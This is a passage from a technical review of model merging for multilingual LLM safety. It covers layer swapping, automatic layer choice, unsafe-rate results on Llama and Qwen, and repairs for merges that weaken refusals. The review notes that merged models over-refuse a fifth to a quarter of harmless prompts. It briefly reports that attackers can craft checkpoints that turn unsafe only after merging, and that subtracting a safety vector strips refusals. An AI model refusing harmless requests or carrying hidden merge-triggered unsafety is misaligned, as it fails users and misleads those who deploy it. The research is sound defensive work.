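|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
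| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

In Swahili and Telugu, the merged model outperformed both of the experts it was made from in all nine pairings of three language experts with three mathematics experts. In Bengali and Japanese, it scored lower on average than the mathematics expert alone.

For Swahili, Bandarkar and colleagues also trained models on the language and mathematics data together. These averaged 32.1%, almost the same as swapping, while TIES merging averaged 29.5%. The researchers argue that swapping can reach higher scores, because their best swapped model scored 37.2% and their best jointly trained model 32.8%. But the swapped model was the best of nine pairings, under the best settings, while the jointly trained model was the best of three runs. The gap between them is 11 problems. The lowest-scoring joint run (31.6%)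 also did better than the lowest-scoring default swap (29.6%).

### Why separately trained layers fit together

It is surprising that layers from two training runs work together at all. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, looked for the reason with four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They compared swapping with three alternatives:

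- data mixing, which trains all the weights on both datasets
- partial training, which freezes the layers that the swap will discard and trains only the rest
- simultaneous training, which alternates between the datasets in a single run and updates a different set of weights for each

They expected simultaneous training to win, because each set of weights can adjust to the other as training goes on. Swapping fully trained experts did slightly better. These are MGSM scores averaged over the four models:

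| Method | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.5 | 25.6 | 7.9 | 19.0 |
| Data mixing | 25.1 | 27.9 | 8.2 | 20.4 |
| Swap after partial training | 25.1 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 20.4 |
| Simultaneous training | 25.9 | 27.9 | 9.3 | 21.0 |
| Swap after full training | 26.7 | 28.7 | 9.2 | 21.5 |

Bandarkar and Peng offer two explanations. First, other researchers have found that fine-tuning a heavily trained chat model changes each layer in a nearly linear way, so adding or replacing one layer's change doesn't affect the others much. Second, training all the weights seems to produce better changes in the layers they keep, even though they discard the changes to the other layers.

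There is little direct evidence for the second explanation. On English mathematics, resetting the outer layers after training beat freezing them beforehand by at most 0.4 points across the three ways the team divided the weights. Swapping also beat data mixing by only 1.1 points, and for each method that divided the weights, the team mostly reported the best of the three divisions, a choice that data mixing did not have. However, the differences between methods were statistically significant in a test of ranks across models and languages, so swapping is probably a little better for mathematics in these languages.

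They found that a language expert's score on general comprehension tests in the target language was the best sign that it would merge well. For a mathematics expert, the best sign was its score in English. Checking these scores first could save a team some trial and error. By analogy, a team would choose its safety expert by how well it refuses harmful requests in English, though the finding may not carry over from mathematics to safety.

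### Where safety training matters

Bandarkar and colleagues mentioned safety as a skill that layer swapping might transfer, and warned that other skills might need different layers. The case for the middle layers is fairly clear for mathematics, but the evidence on safety is mixed.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found a small set of neurons that control refusals in both well-resourced and less-resourced languages. Suppressing these neurons made models less safe across the less-resourced languages, and strengthening them made refusals more consistent.

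Other studies suggest that the upper layers matter for safety. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined eight languages to find the layers where internal features linked to harmful and harmless prompts are strongest. In Qwen and Gemma models, both signals peaked in late layers for every language, and in Llama they did so for five of the eight. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found that English and Chinese had more safety neurons than other languages in layers 25 to 35 of a Qwen model that also reads images. If refusals depend on late layers, taking the top layers from the language expert could remove part of what the safety expert learned. But a signal can be strongest in late layers even if earlier layers do much of the computation that produces it.

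Language training fits the original scheme better. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) compared the weight changes from fine-tuning one base model separately in six languages. In layers 13 to 22, the six changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction). They were much less similar at both ends of the model, so the language-specific changes seem to be in the outer layers. The changes were about equally large at every depth, so measuring their size alone would not have revealed this difference.

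In Shin and Hwang's experts for Bengali, language training changed attention most in the lower and upper layers, while safety training changed it moderately at every depth. In the MLPs, the language changes were stronger in the upper layers, and the safety changes weakened with depth. Because the safety changes were not clearly concentrated in the middle layers, Shin and Hwang chose which layers to swap by measuring them.

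### An automatic rule for choosing layers

Shin and Hwang made one English safety expert and four language experts (Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu) from each of two base models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. For Llama, their fixed swap takes the bottom 8 and top 4 layers from the language expert. For Qwen3, it takes the bottom 4 and top 8. The other layers come from the safety expert.

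The automatic rule comes in two versions. The layer-wise version treats each layer as a unit, and the module-wise version treats the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately. For each unit, the steps are:

1. Divide the size of each expert's change by the size of the base weights: n = ‖θ_expert − θ_base‖ / ‖θ_base‖.
2. Divide n by the sum of that expert's n over all units. The resulting scores p add up to 1 for each expert.
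3. Compute the difference d = p_safety − p_language.
4. If d is above 0.001, take the unit from the safety expert. If d is below −0.001, take it from the language expert. Otherwise average the two, half and half.

Suppose the attention part of layer 3 has base weights of size 50. Safety training changed it by 0.10 and language training by 0.045, so n is 0.0020 for safety and 0.0009 for language. Llama has 64 such modules. If the n values add up to 0.16 for the safety expert and 0.048 for the language expert, the scores are

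p_safety = 0.0020 / 0.16 = 0.0125

p_language = 0.0009 / 0.048 = 0.01875

The difference is −0.00625, so the module comes from the language expert. Safety training changed this module more than twice as much as language training did, but the module accounts for a larger share of the language expert's total change than of the safety expert's. The second step thus corrects for the imbalance when one expert has changed much more overall than the other.

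The threshold is small compared with these scores, which average 1/32 (about 0.031) for a Llama layer and 1/64 (about 0.016) for a module. The rule blends the two experts only when their scores differ by less than about 3% of the average layer score or 6% of the average module score, so in practice it mostly picks one expert or the other.

It also has no setting for how safe the result should be. Each expert's scores add up to 1, so the differences add up to zero, and any lean toward safety in some modules is offset by a lean toward language in others. A team that wants a safer model could shift the cutoff, for example by taking the safety module whenever d is above −0.003. Both versions also assume that the layers that changed most matter most, which was not true for the top layers of the mathematics experts.

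Shin and Hwang chose a threshold of 0.001 after comparing it with a threshold of zero, which never blends, on three ability tests. The 0.001 threshold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, mostly by less than a point, though they describe it as consistently better. They didn't compare the two thresholds on safety, but they did test the safety of different blends in Bengali. On Llama, raising the safety expert's share from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the unsafe rate from 24.8% to 21.0%. On Qwen3, the half-and-half blend was the safest of the three they tried, with an unsafe rate of 14.6%, compared with 19.1% at a share of 0.7.

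### Unsafe rates on Llama 3.1 8B

The test was MultiJail, with two judge models. Each cell gives the unsafe rate according to Gemma 3 27B, then according to Qwen3Guard, in percent:

| Language | Base model | Language expert | Safety expert | Fixed swap | Layer-wise rule | Module-wise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8 / 36.1 | 57.9 / 54.8 | 11.8 / 12.4 | 23.6 / 21.7 | 12.8 / 11.8 | 15.8 / 15.6 |
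| Bengali | 42.8 / 36.6 | 50.0 / 36.9 | 20.0 / 16.6 | 27.3 / 23.2 | 31.2 / 24.8 | 32.0 / 22.3 |
| Swahili | 55.9 / 14.7 | 58.5 / 17.8 | 33.4 / 10.3 | 40.8 / 14.9 | 48.8 / 13.6 | 44.3 / 13.1 |
| Telugu | 47.4 / 42.8 | 49.3 / 41.8 | 31.5 / 24.9 | 34.2 / 25.2 | 32.6 / 24.5 | 33.5 / 26.4 |
| Average | 46.0 / 32.6 | 53.9 / 37.8 | 24.2 / 16.0 | 31.5 / 21.2 | 31.4 / 18.7 | 31.4 / 19.3 |

On average, all three kinds of swap produce models that are far safer than the language expert and also safer than the base model, so swapping does more than restore the safety lost in language tuning. The two judges disagree widely only in Swahili, where both also agreed least with human labels.

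The evidence for choosing layers automatically is much weaker. The module-wise and layer-wise versions of the rule both average 31.4% by Gemma's labels, and the fixed swap averages 31.5%. The rule does far better in Korean but worse in Bengali and Swahili. Without Korean, the averages are 34.1% for the fixed swap, 36.6% for the module-wise rule and 37.5% for the layer-wise rule. The three are about equal by Qwen3Guard's labels when Korean is excluded, at 21.1%, 20.6% and 21.0% respectively.

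Shin and Hwang report that the layer-wise rule beat the fixed swap in 14 of 20 comparisons across both base models. Four of the 20 are averages of the others, and without them the count is 11 of 16. Those 16 come from only eight pairs of model and language, because two judges labeled the same answers for each pair. The rule won under both judges in four of the eight pairs, all in Korean or Telugu.

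Korean also explains much of the difference between swapping and blending on Llama. In Korean, the TIES merge had an unsafe rate of 42.5% by Gemma's labels, worse than the base model. In the other three languages, it averaged 33.1% by Gemma and 18.8% by Qwen3Guard, making it the safest merge there by both judges. The Korean expert was trained with a much higher learning rate, so it probably moved furthest from the base model and determined the outcome of too many sign elections in TIES. A swap keeps the safety expert's layers intact however far the language expert has moved. This may be the main advantage of swapping, so TIES is also worth testing when the language expert is lightly trained.

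The safety expert is safer than the swapped models in nearly every language. The only exceptions are in Korean and Telugu, where Qwen3Guard rated the layer-wise merges slightly safer.

### Unsafe rates on Qwen3 8B

The results on Qwen3 are much less encouraging:

| Language | Base model | Language expert | Safety expert | Fixed swap | Layer-wise rule | Module-wise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
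| Korean | 10.7 / 11.0 | 44.6 / 40.1 | 6.6 / 6.4 | 7.1 / 7.0 | 6.4 / 6.8 | 6.6 / 8.6 |
| Bengali | 32.0 / 17.0 | 36.8 / 20.1 | 31.5 / 14.4 | 31.0 / 15.4 | 26.3 / 15.7 | 29.7 / 15.4 |
| Swahili | 72.9 / 27.2 | 73.4 / 27.9 | 75.8 / 31.4 | 74.8 / 29.5 | 74.3 / 29.9 | 73.0 / 29.4 |
| Telugu | 50.0 / 33.5 | 52.8 / 41.2 | 51.2 / 34.3 | 47.1 / 34.5 | 45.5 / 33.7 | 48.4 / 33.7 |
| Average | 41.4 / 22.2 | 51.9 / 32.3 | 41.3 / 21.6 | 40.0 / 21.6 | 38.1 / 21.5 | 39.4 / 21.8 |

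In Korean, language tuning had raised the unsafe rate from about 11% to over 40%, and all three swaps brought it below 9%. In the other languages, the merged models were about as unsafe as the base model. The layer-wise rule did best in Bengali by Gemma's labels, but by Qwen3Guard's labels it was no better than the fixed swap.

The likely reason is that the safety expert's training helped little outside English. It cut the unsafe rate in English from 21.9% to 1.9%, but left the rate close to the base model's in Bengali and Telugu and about three points above it in Swahili. By Gemma's labels, the unsafe rate in Swahili stayed near 74% under every treatment.

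Weak Swahili ability may be part of the explanation. Bandarkar and Peng tested Swahili reading with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. Qwen2.5 7B, from the generation before Qwen3, scored 37.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.1%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* found that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less well in low-resource languages than in English, and that attacks succeed more often in languages where separation falls further below the English level. If Qwen3 has this problem in Swahili, choosing different layers will not help.

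### What the merged models can still do

Shin and Hwang tested ability with MMMLU (knowledge questions), BELEBELE (reading comprehension) and MGSM. These are the averages for the automatic rule over the four languages:

| Model and rule | MMMLU | BELEBELE | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer-wise | 36.0 | 56.2 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, module-wise | 36.2 | 55.8 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer-wise | 40.6 | 70.7 | 55.4 |
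| Qwen3 8B, module-wise | 40.7 | 70.6 | 56.4 |

The layer-wise merge scores about one point higher than the Llama base model on BELEBELE, a reading test. The base model's scores for the four languages average 55.1, but the printed average is 50.1, which would make the gain six points.

Merging did little harm to ability, but the language experts hardly beat the base model on these tests, so there was little to lose. The Llama safety expert was safer than the merges on average and lost about two points of ability at most. On this evidence, a team using Llama would do better to release the safety expert and skip both the language training and the merge. Layer swapping makes more sense when the language expert has learned something substantial, for instance through continued pretraining in a language the base model writes badly. Bandarkar and Peng tried swapping after continued pretraining with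 Qwen2.5 in Bengali. The results broadly agreed with their main ones, but the experiment was small and covered only mathematics.

All three tests have short answers, so they are a weak measure of how well a merged model writes. In one of Shin and Hwang's examples of a safer answer, a user asks in Swahili how to ruin someone's reputation at work. The base model lists methods. The merged model's reply opens with a garbled sentence that literally means it *can* give information about ways to harm a person, then offers advice on working respectfully. The answer is harmless, but a Swahili speaker would find it confusing. The benchmarks also don't measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from refusing too much.

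### Setting the boundaries by hand

Shin and Hwang also moved the boundaries of the fixed swap on Llama 3.1 8B in Bengali. The first column gives the numbers of bottom and top layers from the language expert, and the last averages the three ability tests:

| Language layers (bottom + top) | Unsafe, Gemma | Unsafe, Qwen3Guard | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 2 | 23.8% | 19.4% | 41.9 |
| 6 + 4 | 26.4% | 17.8% | 44.1 |
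| 6 + 6 | 26.4% | 20.6% | 42.3 |
| 8 + 2 | 30.8% | 22.9% | 44.0 |
| 8 + 4 | 27.3% | 23.2% | 44.5 |
| 8 + 6 | 28.9% | 21.6% | 45.0 |
| 10 + 2 | 37.1% | 28.9% | 42.8 |
| 10 + 4 | 34.3% | 25.7% | 43.9 |
| 10 + 6 | 36.2% | 30.2% | 42.3 |

They take these results as a sign that hand-set boundaries are unreliable and that a systematic rule is needed. The table can also be read the opposite way, since both judges rated all six settings with 6 or 8 bottom layers safer in Bengali than the layer-wise rule (31.2% and 24.8%).

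Swapping 10 bottom layers instead of 6 raised the unsafe rate by about 9 to 10 percentage points on average, while the number of top layers swapped made no consistent difference. The total number of safety layers doesn't explain the increase. The 6 + 6, 8 + 4 and 10 + 2 settings all take 20 layers from the safety expert, but their unsafe rates by Gemma's labels are 26.4%, 27.3% and 37.1%. For Bengali on this model, the safety training in layers 6 to 9 seems important and the training in the top few layers much less so, although other studies find the strongest safety signals late in the network.

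The ability scores are less informative. They vary by only three points, and one of the three tests, MMMLU in Bengali, adds almost no information because every setting scored between 23% and 26%, about what guessing among four options would give.

For a 32-layer Llama model, swapping the bottom 6 and top 4 layers is a reasonable first try. Compared with Shin and Hwang's default of 8 and 4, it was slightly safer by Gemma's labels and about five points safer by Qwen3Guard's. It lowered ability by less than half a point. With 315 prompts, an unsafe rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a team should confirm the choice on its own prompts. Qwen3 has 36 layers and may need different boundaries.

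Fixed boundaries also suit a team that serves several languages, because the safety layers in the middle are the same for all of them. With the 6 + 4 setting, the team could store the 22 shared layers once and load ten more for each language. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) finds that the last layers of translation models for different languages are the hardest to average, and proposes a similar design that merges the lower and middle layers and selects the last layers by target language. Its evidence for this design is preliminary and comes from replacing the final layers of a merged model that translates from English into Indian languages.

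## When merging weakens refusals, and how to repair it

In most experiments so far, merging made a language expert refuse harmful requests more often. But merging can also leave a model less safe than one or even both of the models that went into it. Nearly all the research on these failures and their repairs uses English, with experts in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. The same arithmetic applies to language experts, but each result carries over to them only under certain conditions.

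### An unsafe ingredient

The most direct way to lose refusals is to merge in a model that rarely refuses. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that the merged models inherited the expert models' unsafe behavior along with their skills. The usual merging rules use only the sizes and signs of the weight changes, so they can't separate an expert's new skill from its loss of refusals.

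Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, give figures for this effect. They merged Llama 3 8B Instruct with a code model and a mathematics model from the same family, then tested the results on two English sets of harmful requests. These are the unsafe rates:

| Model (Llama 3 8B, 2025) | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| Code model | 61.3% | 90.4% |
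| Instruct + code, task arithmetic | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| Instruct + code, TIES | 45.0% | 46.4% |
| Mathematics model | 42.0% | 50.6% |
| Instruct + mathematics, task arithmetic | 26.5% | 28.9% |
| Instruct + mathematics, TIES | 35.8% | 37.1% |

All four merges fell between their two parents in safety, and TIES did worse than task arithmetic each time. With Mistral 7B, however, the TIES merge was less safe than either parent. Its unsafe rate on HarmBench was 62.0%, compared with 54.8% for the Instruct model and 46.0% for the mathematics model. On SORRY-Bench its unsafe rate was 79.8%, ten points above that of the less safe parent. A team therefore can't assume that a merge will be at least as safe as its less safe parent.

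The damage also depends on the merging method. Merging the Llama Instruct and code models with Model Stock, an averaging method, produced a model with an unsafe rate of 17.3% on HarmBench, lower than the Instruct model's own. But Model Stock did little to preserve safety in the merge with the mathematics model (36.0%), and on Mistral it produced a model that could no longer follow instructions.

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that choose merging coefficients by scoring candidates on sample data. If the samples cover only mathematics, a candidate's score does not depend on whether it preserves refusals. They therefore generated synthetic examples for safety and for each expert's subject, and included both in the scoring data. The search then optimized for safety as well as the experts' subjects, and the resulting models did well on both.

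They tested subject experts, not language experts. Merging language experts very probably causes the same failure, since the language expert is often the less safe of the models being merged. For example, Shin and Hwang's TIES merge for Korean on Llama was less safe than the base model. To apply the remedy to language experts, the team would need safety examples in the target language and a judge model that can score answers in it.

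### Blending back towards the base model

Averaging a chat model with its pretrained base can also weaken refusals. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tried this kind of merge in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* because instruction tuning makes models overconfident, and blending some of the base model back in partly corrects that. On Gemma 3 12B, a merge with 40% of the chat model scored 44.3% on a hard knowledge test, against 39.8% for the chat model alone. The merge also reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by more than half.

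The effect on safety was much worse. The table shows scores on ToxiGen, the benchmark of toxic statements that *BYOL* also used, and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Higher scores are better on both.

| Share of the chat model | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, IFEval | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
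| 70% | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |

Blending just 10% of the base model into Gemma's chat model lowered its ToxiGen score by 28 points, about two-thirds of the gap between the chat model and the base model. Instruction following fell by only one point. Poor instruction following can signal that refusals have weakened, but a model can still follow instructions well after losing much of its safety training.

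Such merges are not guaranteed to be as safe as the base model, because weights that lie between those of two models can produce behavior that does not lie between theirs. Hu and colleagues argue that the merges add no new risk because the base model is already public. They call it a "safety floor" and say any merge is "inherently at least as safe". Their own results contradict this. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, worse than the base model's 60.3. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where lower is safer, every Gemma merge scored higher than both the base and the chat model. The differences are small, and some may be noise.

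Being at least as safe as the base model would be a poor standard, even if merged models reliably met it. People who use a merged model would otherwise be using the chat model, so they lose whatever safety the merge removes. The base model is also bad at carrying out any request, harmful or not. A merge that follows instructions almost as well as the chat model but has lost much of its safety training could therefore be more useful than the base model to someone with harmful aims. Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety testing before such a merge is released, but neither of their own two tests measures refusals, and both are in English.

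Whether this kind of dilution affects a language merge depends on the expert's ancestor. Suppose the team takes half of a chat model and half of a language expert. If the expert came from the pretrained base, the result is

θ_pretrained + ½ τ_chat + ½ τ_language

and half of the chat training is gone. If the expert came from the chat model itself, the result is

θ_chat + ½ τ_language

and the chat training remains in full, with only half of the changes that may have weakened it. A team that intends to average should therefore start its language training from the chat model where it can. The share of the chat model doesn't determine the damage by itself, however. *BYOL*'s Chichewa merge contained only 40% of Gemma 3's chat model and still scored 77.6 on ToxiGen, perhaps because its language expert had also been through instruction tuning.

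Multiplying the chat vector by more than 1 is a risky way to compensate. When Hu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 1.1 to 2.0, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, and the score on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. Smaller problems may not show up in benchmark scores. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covers sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and reports that merging for alignment can produce degenerate text even when overall performance seems to improve. People who speak the target language should read some of the merged model's longer answers.

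### Refusal that crowds out other abilities

A merge can keep refusals but lose something else. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two experts from Gemma 3 1B's chat model. One learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals). They then merged the experts with equal weights.

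| Model (Gemma 3 1B, 2026) | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All the merged models still refused, but they could no longer grade. SLERP gave almost the same result as linear averaging because mergekit's SLERP switches to linear averaging when the weights are nearly parallel, as they were here.

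Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference in size between the two task vectors. The refusal expert was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading expert on about 9,000, and the refusal expert's weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer. Where the two experts' changes had conflicting signs, the TIES merge kept the refusal expert's sign 73.5% of the time. The task vectors were close to orthogonal overall (their cosine was 0.011), so opposite directions don't explain the loss.

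A second run partly supports this explanation. The team retrained the refusal expert on 9,000 examples, which made far fewer large changes to the weights. With DARE-TIES, grading accuracy then rose to 20.0%, while the refusal rate on jailbreaks fell to 29.2%, about the same as for the original chat model. But the linear, SLERP and TIES merges still graded at most 10.5% of the prompts correctly, so the amount of data is only part of the cause. The new refusal expert was also weaker on its own (77.0%), which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

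On the grading task, random guessing among four levels would get 25% right, but the chat model got 0.3%, which suggests that it mostly fails to answer in the required form. The merged models may therefore have lost the tendency to answer with a grade rather than the ability to recognize harm.

The loss on harmless prompts is easier to interpret. The chat model answered 92.9% of them, while the merged models answered only 73% to 81%, so they refused about a fifth to a quarter of harmless requests. A team that looked only at unsafe rates would not notice these refusals.

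Choudhary and colleagues tested one very small model, in English. If the relative size of the updates explains their result, a large safety update could also make a merged Bengali model refuse harmless questions or lose some of its Bengali. Comparing the norms of the two updates gives some warning. Checking which parts of the network survived is less reliable, since every merge they tested kept at least 49% of the attention heads that grading depended on and still failed at grading.

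### Where the checkpoints come from

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that attackers can prepare models that refuse harmful requests on their own but become unsafe once someone merges them. A team should therefore merge only checkpoints of known origin, which means downloading models from the developer's official page, recording the exact version, and preferring experts it has trained itself. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting the safety vector from a safety-tuned model can remove its safety training, so an unofficial copy of a well-known model may refuse much less than the original.

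The attack experiments covered nine models and four merging algorithms. The risk doesn't depend on the target language, but small communities often have only one or two adapted models to choose from, sometimes by unknown authors. The team has to test such a model both by itself and after merging.

### Merging the tuned model back with the original

The simplest repair needs no safety data and no further training. After fine-tuning a chat model for a new task, a team averages its weights with those of the original chat model, giving the tuned model a share λ. This scales down the changes from fine-tuning. It works if the scaling reduces the loss of safety more than it reduces the new skill.

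Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested the method on three chat models and four tasks, with LoRA and at most about 9,000 training examples per task. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best task score on held-out data. These are the unsafe rates on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful English instructions, before and after merging:

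| Task | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 2B chat | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tuning | 1.2% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | 12.4% → 6.4% | 0.5% → 0.0% | 17.9% → 12.3% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% → 4.1% | 1.9% → 1.2% | 12.4% → 11.1% |
| Writing code | 11.7% → 4.3% | 5.8% → 3.0% | 8.0% → 7.9% |
| Using software tools | 3.5% → 2.4% | 0.1% → 0.2% | 8.1% → 9.4% |

The repair works best on models whose safety was most damaged. It cut the medical Llama model's unsafe rate by almost 35 points, but had little effect on three of the four Qwen models. Merging raised the task score in nine of the twelve cases and lowered it only slightly in the other three. On Llama, it also restored most of the instruction-following ability lost in fine-tuning.

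The medical Llama model also shows the danger of choosing λ by task score alone. The linear and SLERP merges had almost the same task scores (0.574 and 0.579), but their unsafe rates were 4.1% and 24.3%. At equal shares, the two rules should give nearly identical models, so the gap in safety probably arose because tuning on the held-out data led to different shares. Scoring the candidates on harmful prompts as well would have avoided this.

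Farn and colleagues tested their method only in English and name other languages as an open question. For it to work on a language expert, the original chat model would have to refuse well in the target language. In Shin and Hwang's tests, Qwen3 8B did so in Korean, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was much weaker. The expert would also have to stay fluent when merging shrinks the weight changes from its language training. That is more likely after a short LoRA run than after continued pretraining, where the model has to learn much more.

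A similar repair exists for expert models trained from a pretrained model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) blends the task vector of a medicine or finance expert with the chat vector of the general model. The merged models scored about as well on safety benchmarks as a strongly aligned model and kept their subject knowledge. *BYOL* did something close to this for Chichewa and Māori.

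### Merging only the layers that fail a safety test

SafeMERGE changes only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have moved away from safety. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start with a chat model, its pretrained base, and a LoRA update Δ from fine-tuning on a task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the chat model separately on safety examples, which gives a second update, Δ_safe. The team tried 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the safest model.
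2. For each weight matrix, compute what chat training changed, V = W_chat − W_pretrained, and from it the matrix C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖. Multiplying an update by C emphasizes the directions in which chat training changed that matrix.
3. Compute the cosine between Δ and CΔ. A value near 1 means that fine-tuning worked mostly in the same directions as chat training.
4. If the cosine reaches a chosen threshold, keep Δ. If it is lower, replace Δ with αΔ + (1 − α)Δ_safe.

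For example, if chat training changed the two weights of a matrix with one input and two outputs by (0.3, 0.1), a task update of (0.2, 0) would score 0.95 and an update of (0, 0.2) would score 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the method keeps the first update and blends the second with the safety update.

Reversing the sign of an update doesn't change its score, because V appears twice in C. An update of (−0.2, 0) undoes part of the chat training, yet it also scores 0.95 and passes. The test therefore detects whether fine-tuning acted along the same directions as chat training, but not whether it strengthened or weakened that training.

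The method still did well in practice. The table gives task accuracy, then the unsafe rate on DirectHarm, a set of harmful English prompts. For "Mixed data", the team fine-tuned one model on the task examples plus 2,500 safety examples.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Mixed data | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, mathematics | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 26.0 / 7.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
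| Llama 2 7B Chat, medical questions | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 71.2 / 12.2 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct, mathematics | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 72.7 / 13.7 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct, medical questions | 73.6 / 18.2 | 79.6 / 26.0 | 80.0 / 12.5 | 80.3 / 8.5 |

SafeMERGE lowered Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 points and slightly raised the Qwen models' accuracy. It also made Qwen much safer than the original model. Merging back with the original is not designed to do this, and the improvement comes from the separate safety expert. By comparison, RESTA made the medical Llama model a little safer (5.8%) but undid most of what it had learned, lowering its accuracy to 57.1%.

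Safety examples made up only about 1% of the medical mix, which is probably too few for a fair comparison between mixed data and SafeMERGE. They made up as much as 28% of the mathematics mix, where the two methods tied on Llama, though SafeMERGE was still ahead on Qwen.

The repair doesn't need many changes. LoRA trained two matrices in each layer. SafeMERGE blended 28 of the 64 in the medical Llama model and 34 of the 56 in the mathematics Qwen model, and Djuhera and colleagues found that blending as few as eight greatly reduced harmful answers. Giving the safety update a 10% to 40% share of the blend usually produced the best balance. DARE did about as well as plain averaging, while TIES was unreliable and often left the model no safer than before.

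These experiments were all in English, with small LoRA updates. For a language expert, the cosine test would have to separate changes that harm safety from changes that only teach the language. It may not do so, because V comes mostly from English chat training. A Bengali update might score low in almost every layer because it concerns Bengali, and the method would then become an ordinary blend of all the layers. The safety expert would also have to refuse in the target language. Shin and Hwang's expert did so in Bengali on Llama 3.1, but not in Swahili on Qwen3.

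### Keeping the important weights of each expert apart

Ma and colleagues blame the loss of refusals on two faults in ordinary merging. Rules such as TIES select changes by size instead of importance, and changes from different experts collide in the same weights. Their method, LED-Merging, has three steps, which give it its name:

1. Locate: run each expert and the base model on example questions and answers for that expert's task. Multiply every weight by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the answers depend on it.
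2. Elect: for each expert, keep only the weights that rank near the top in both the expert and the base model.
3. Disjoint: if more than one expert elects the same weight, remove it from all of their lists.

The method then adds each expert's changes to the base model, but only for the weights still on its list. Recall the four-weight example, with safety changes of (0.4, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2) and language changes of (−0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1). Suppose safety elects the first and fourth weights and language elects the first and third. Both want the first weight, so it keeps its base value, and the merged change is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.2). TIES gave that weight to the language expert. (As Ma and colleagues print the formula for the third step, it removes nothing when there are only two experts. This is probably a slip, but a team that merges one safety expert with one language expert should check the code.)

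On Llama 3 8B, merging the Instruct and code models this way gave an unsafe rate of 14.8% on HarmBench, compared with 38.0% for task arithmetic and 21.5% for the Instruct model alone. The merged model scored 47.2% on one programming test, where the code model scored 33.6%, and 37.8% on another, where the code model scored 42.7%.

Mathematics scores fell much more. When Ma and colleagues merged all three models, the result solved 52.4% of a set of school problems, about two-thirds of what the mathematics model (79.0%) or the Instruct model (81.1%) solved alone, although they describe this as preserving 95% of performance. Other merging rules lost about as much or more on these models. On Mistral 7B, LED-Merging reduced the unsafe rate on HarmBench to 16.0%, compared with 55.8% for task arithmetic. But it scored 50.3% in mathematics, while task arithmetic scored 60.9%. LED-Merging's score was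 no better than the Instruct model's, so it lost nearly all of the new skill on this test.

The merged model's unsafe rate of 16.0% is also surprisingly low, given that its two parents had rates of 54.8% and 46.0%. The method may have removed changes that suppressed refusals, or the merged model may refuse too much in general. Ma and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

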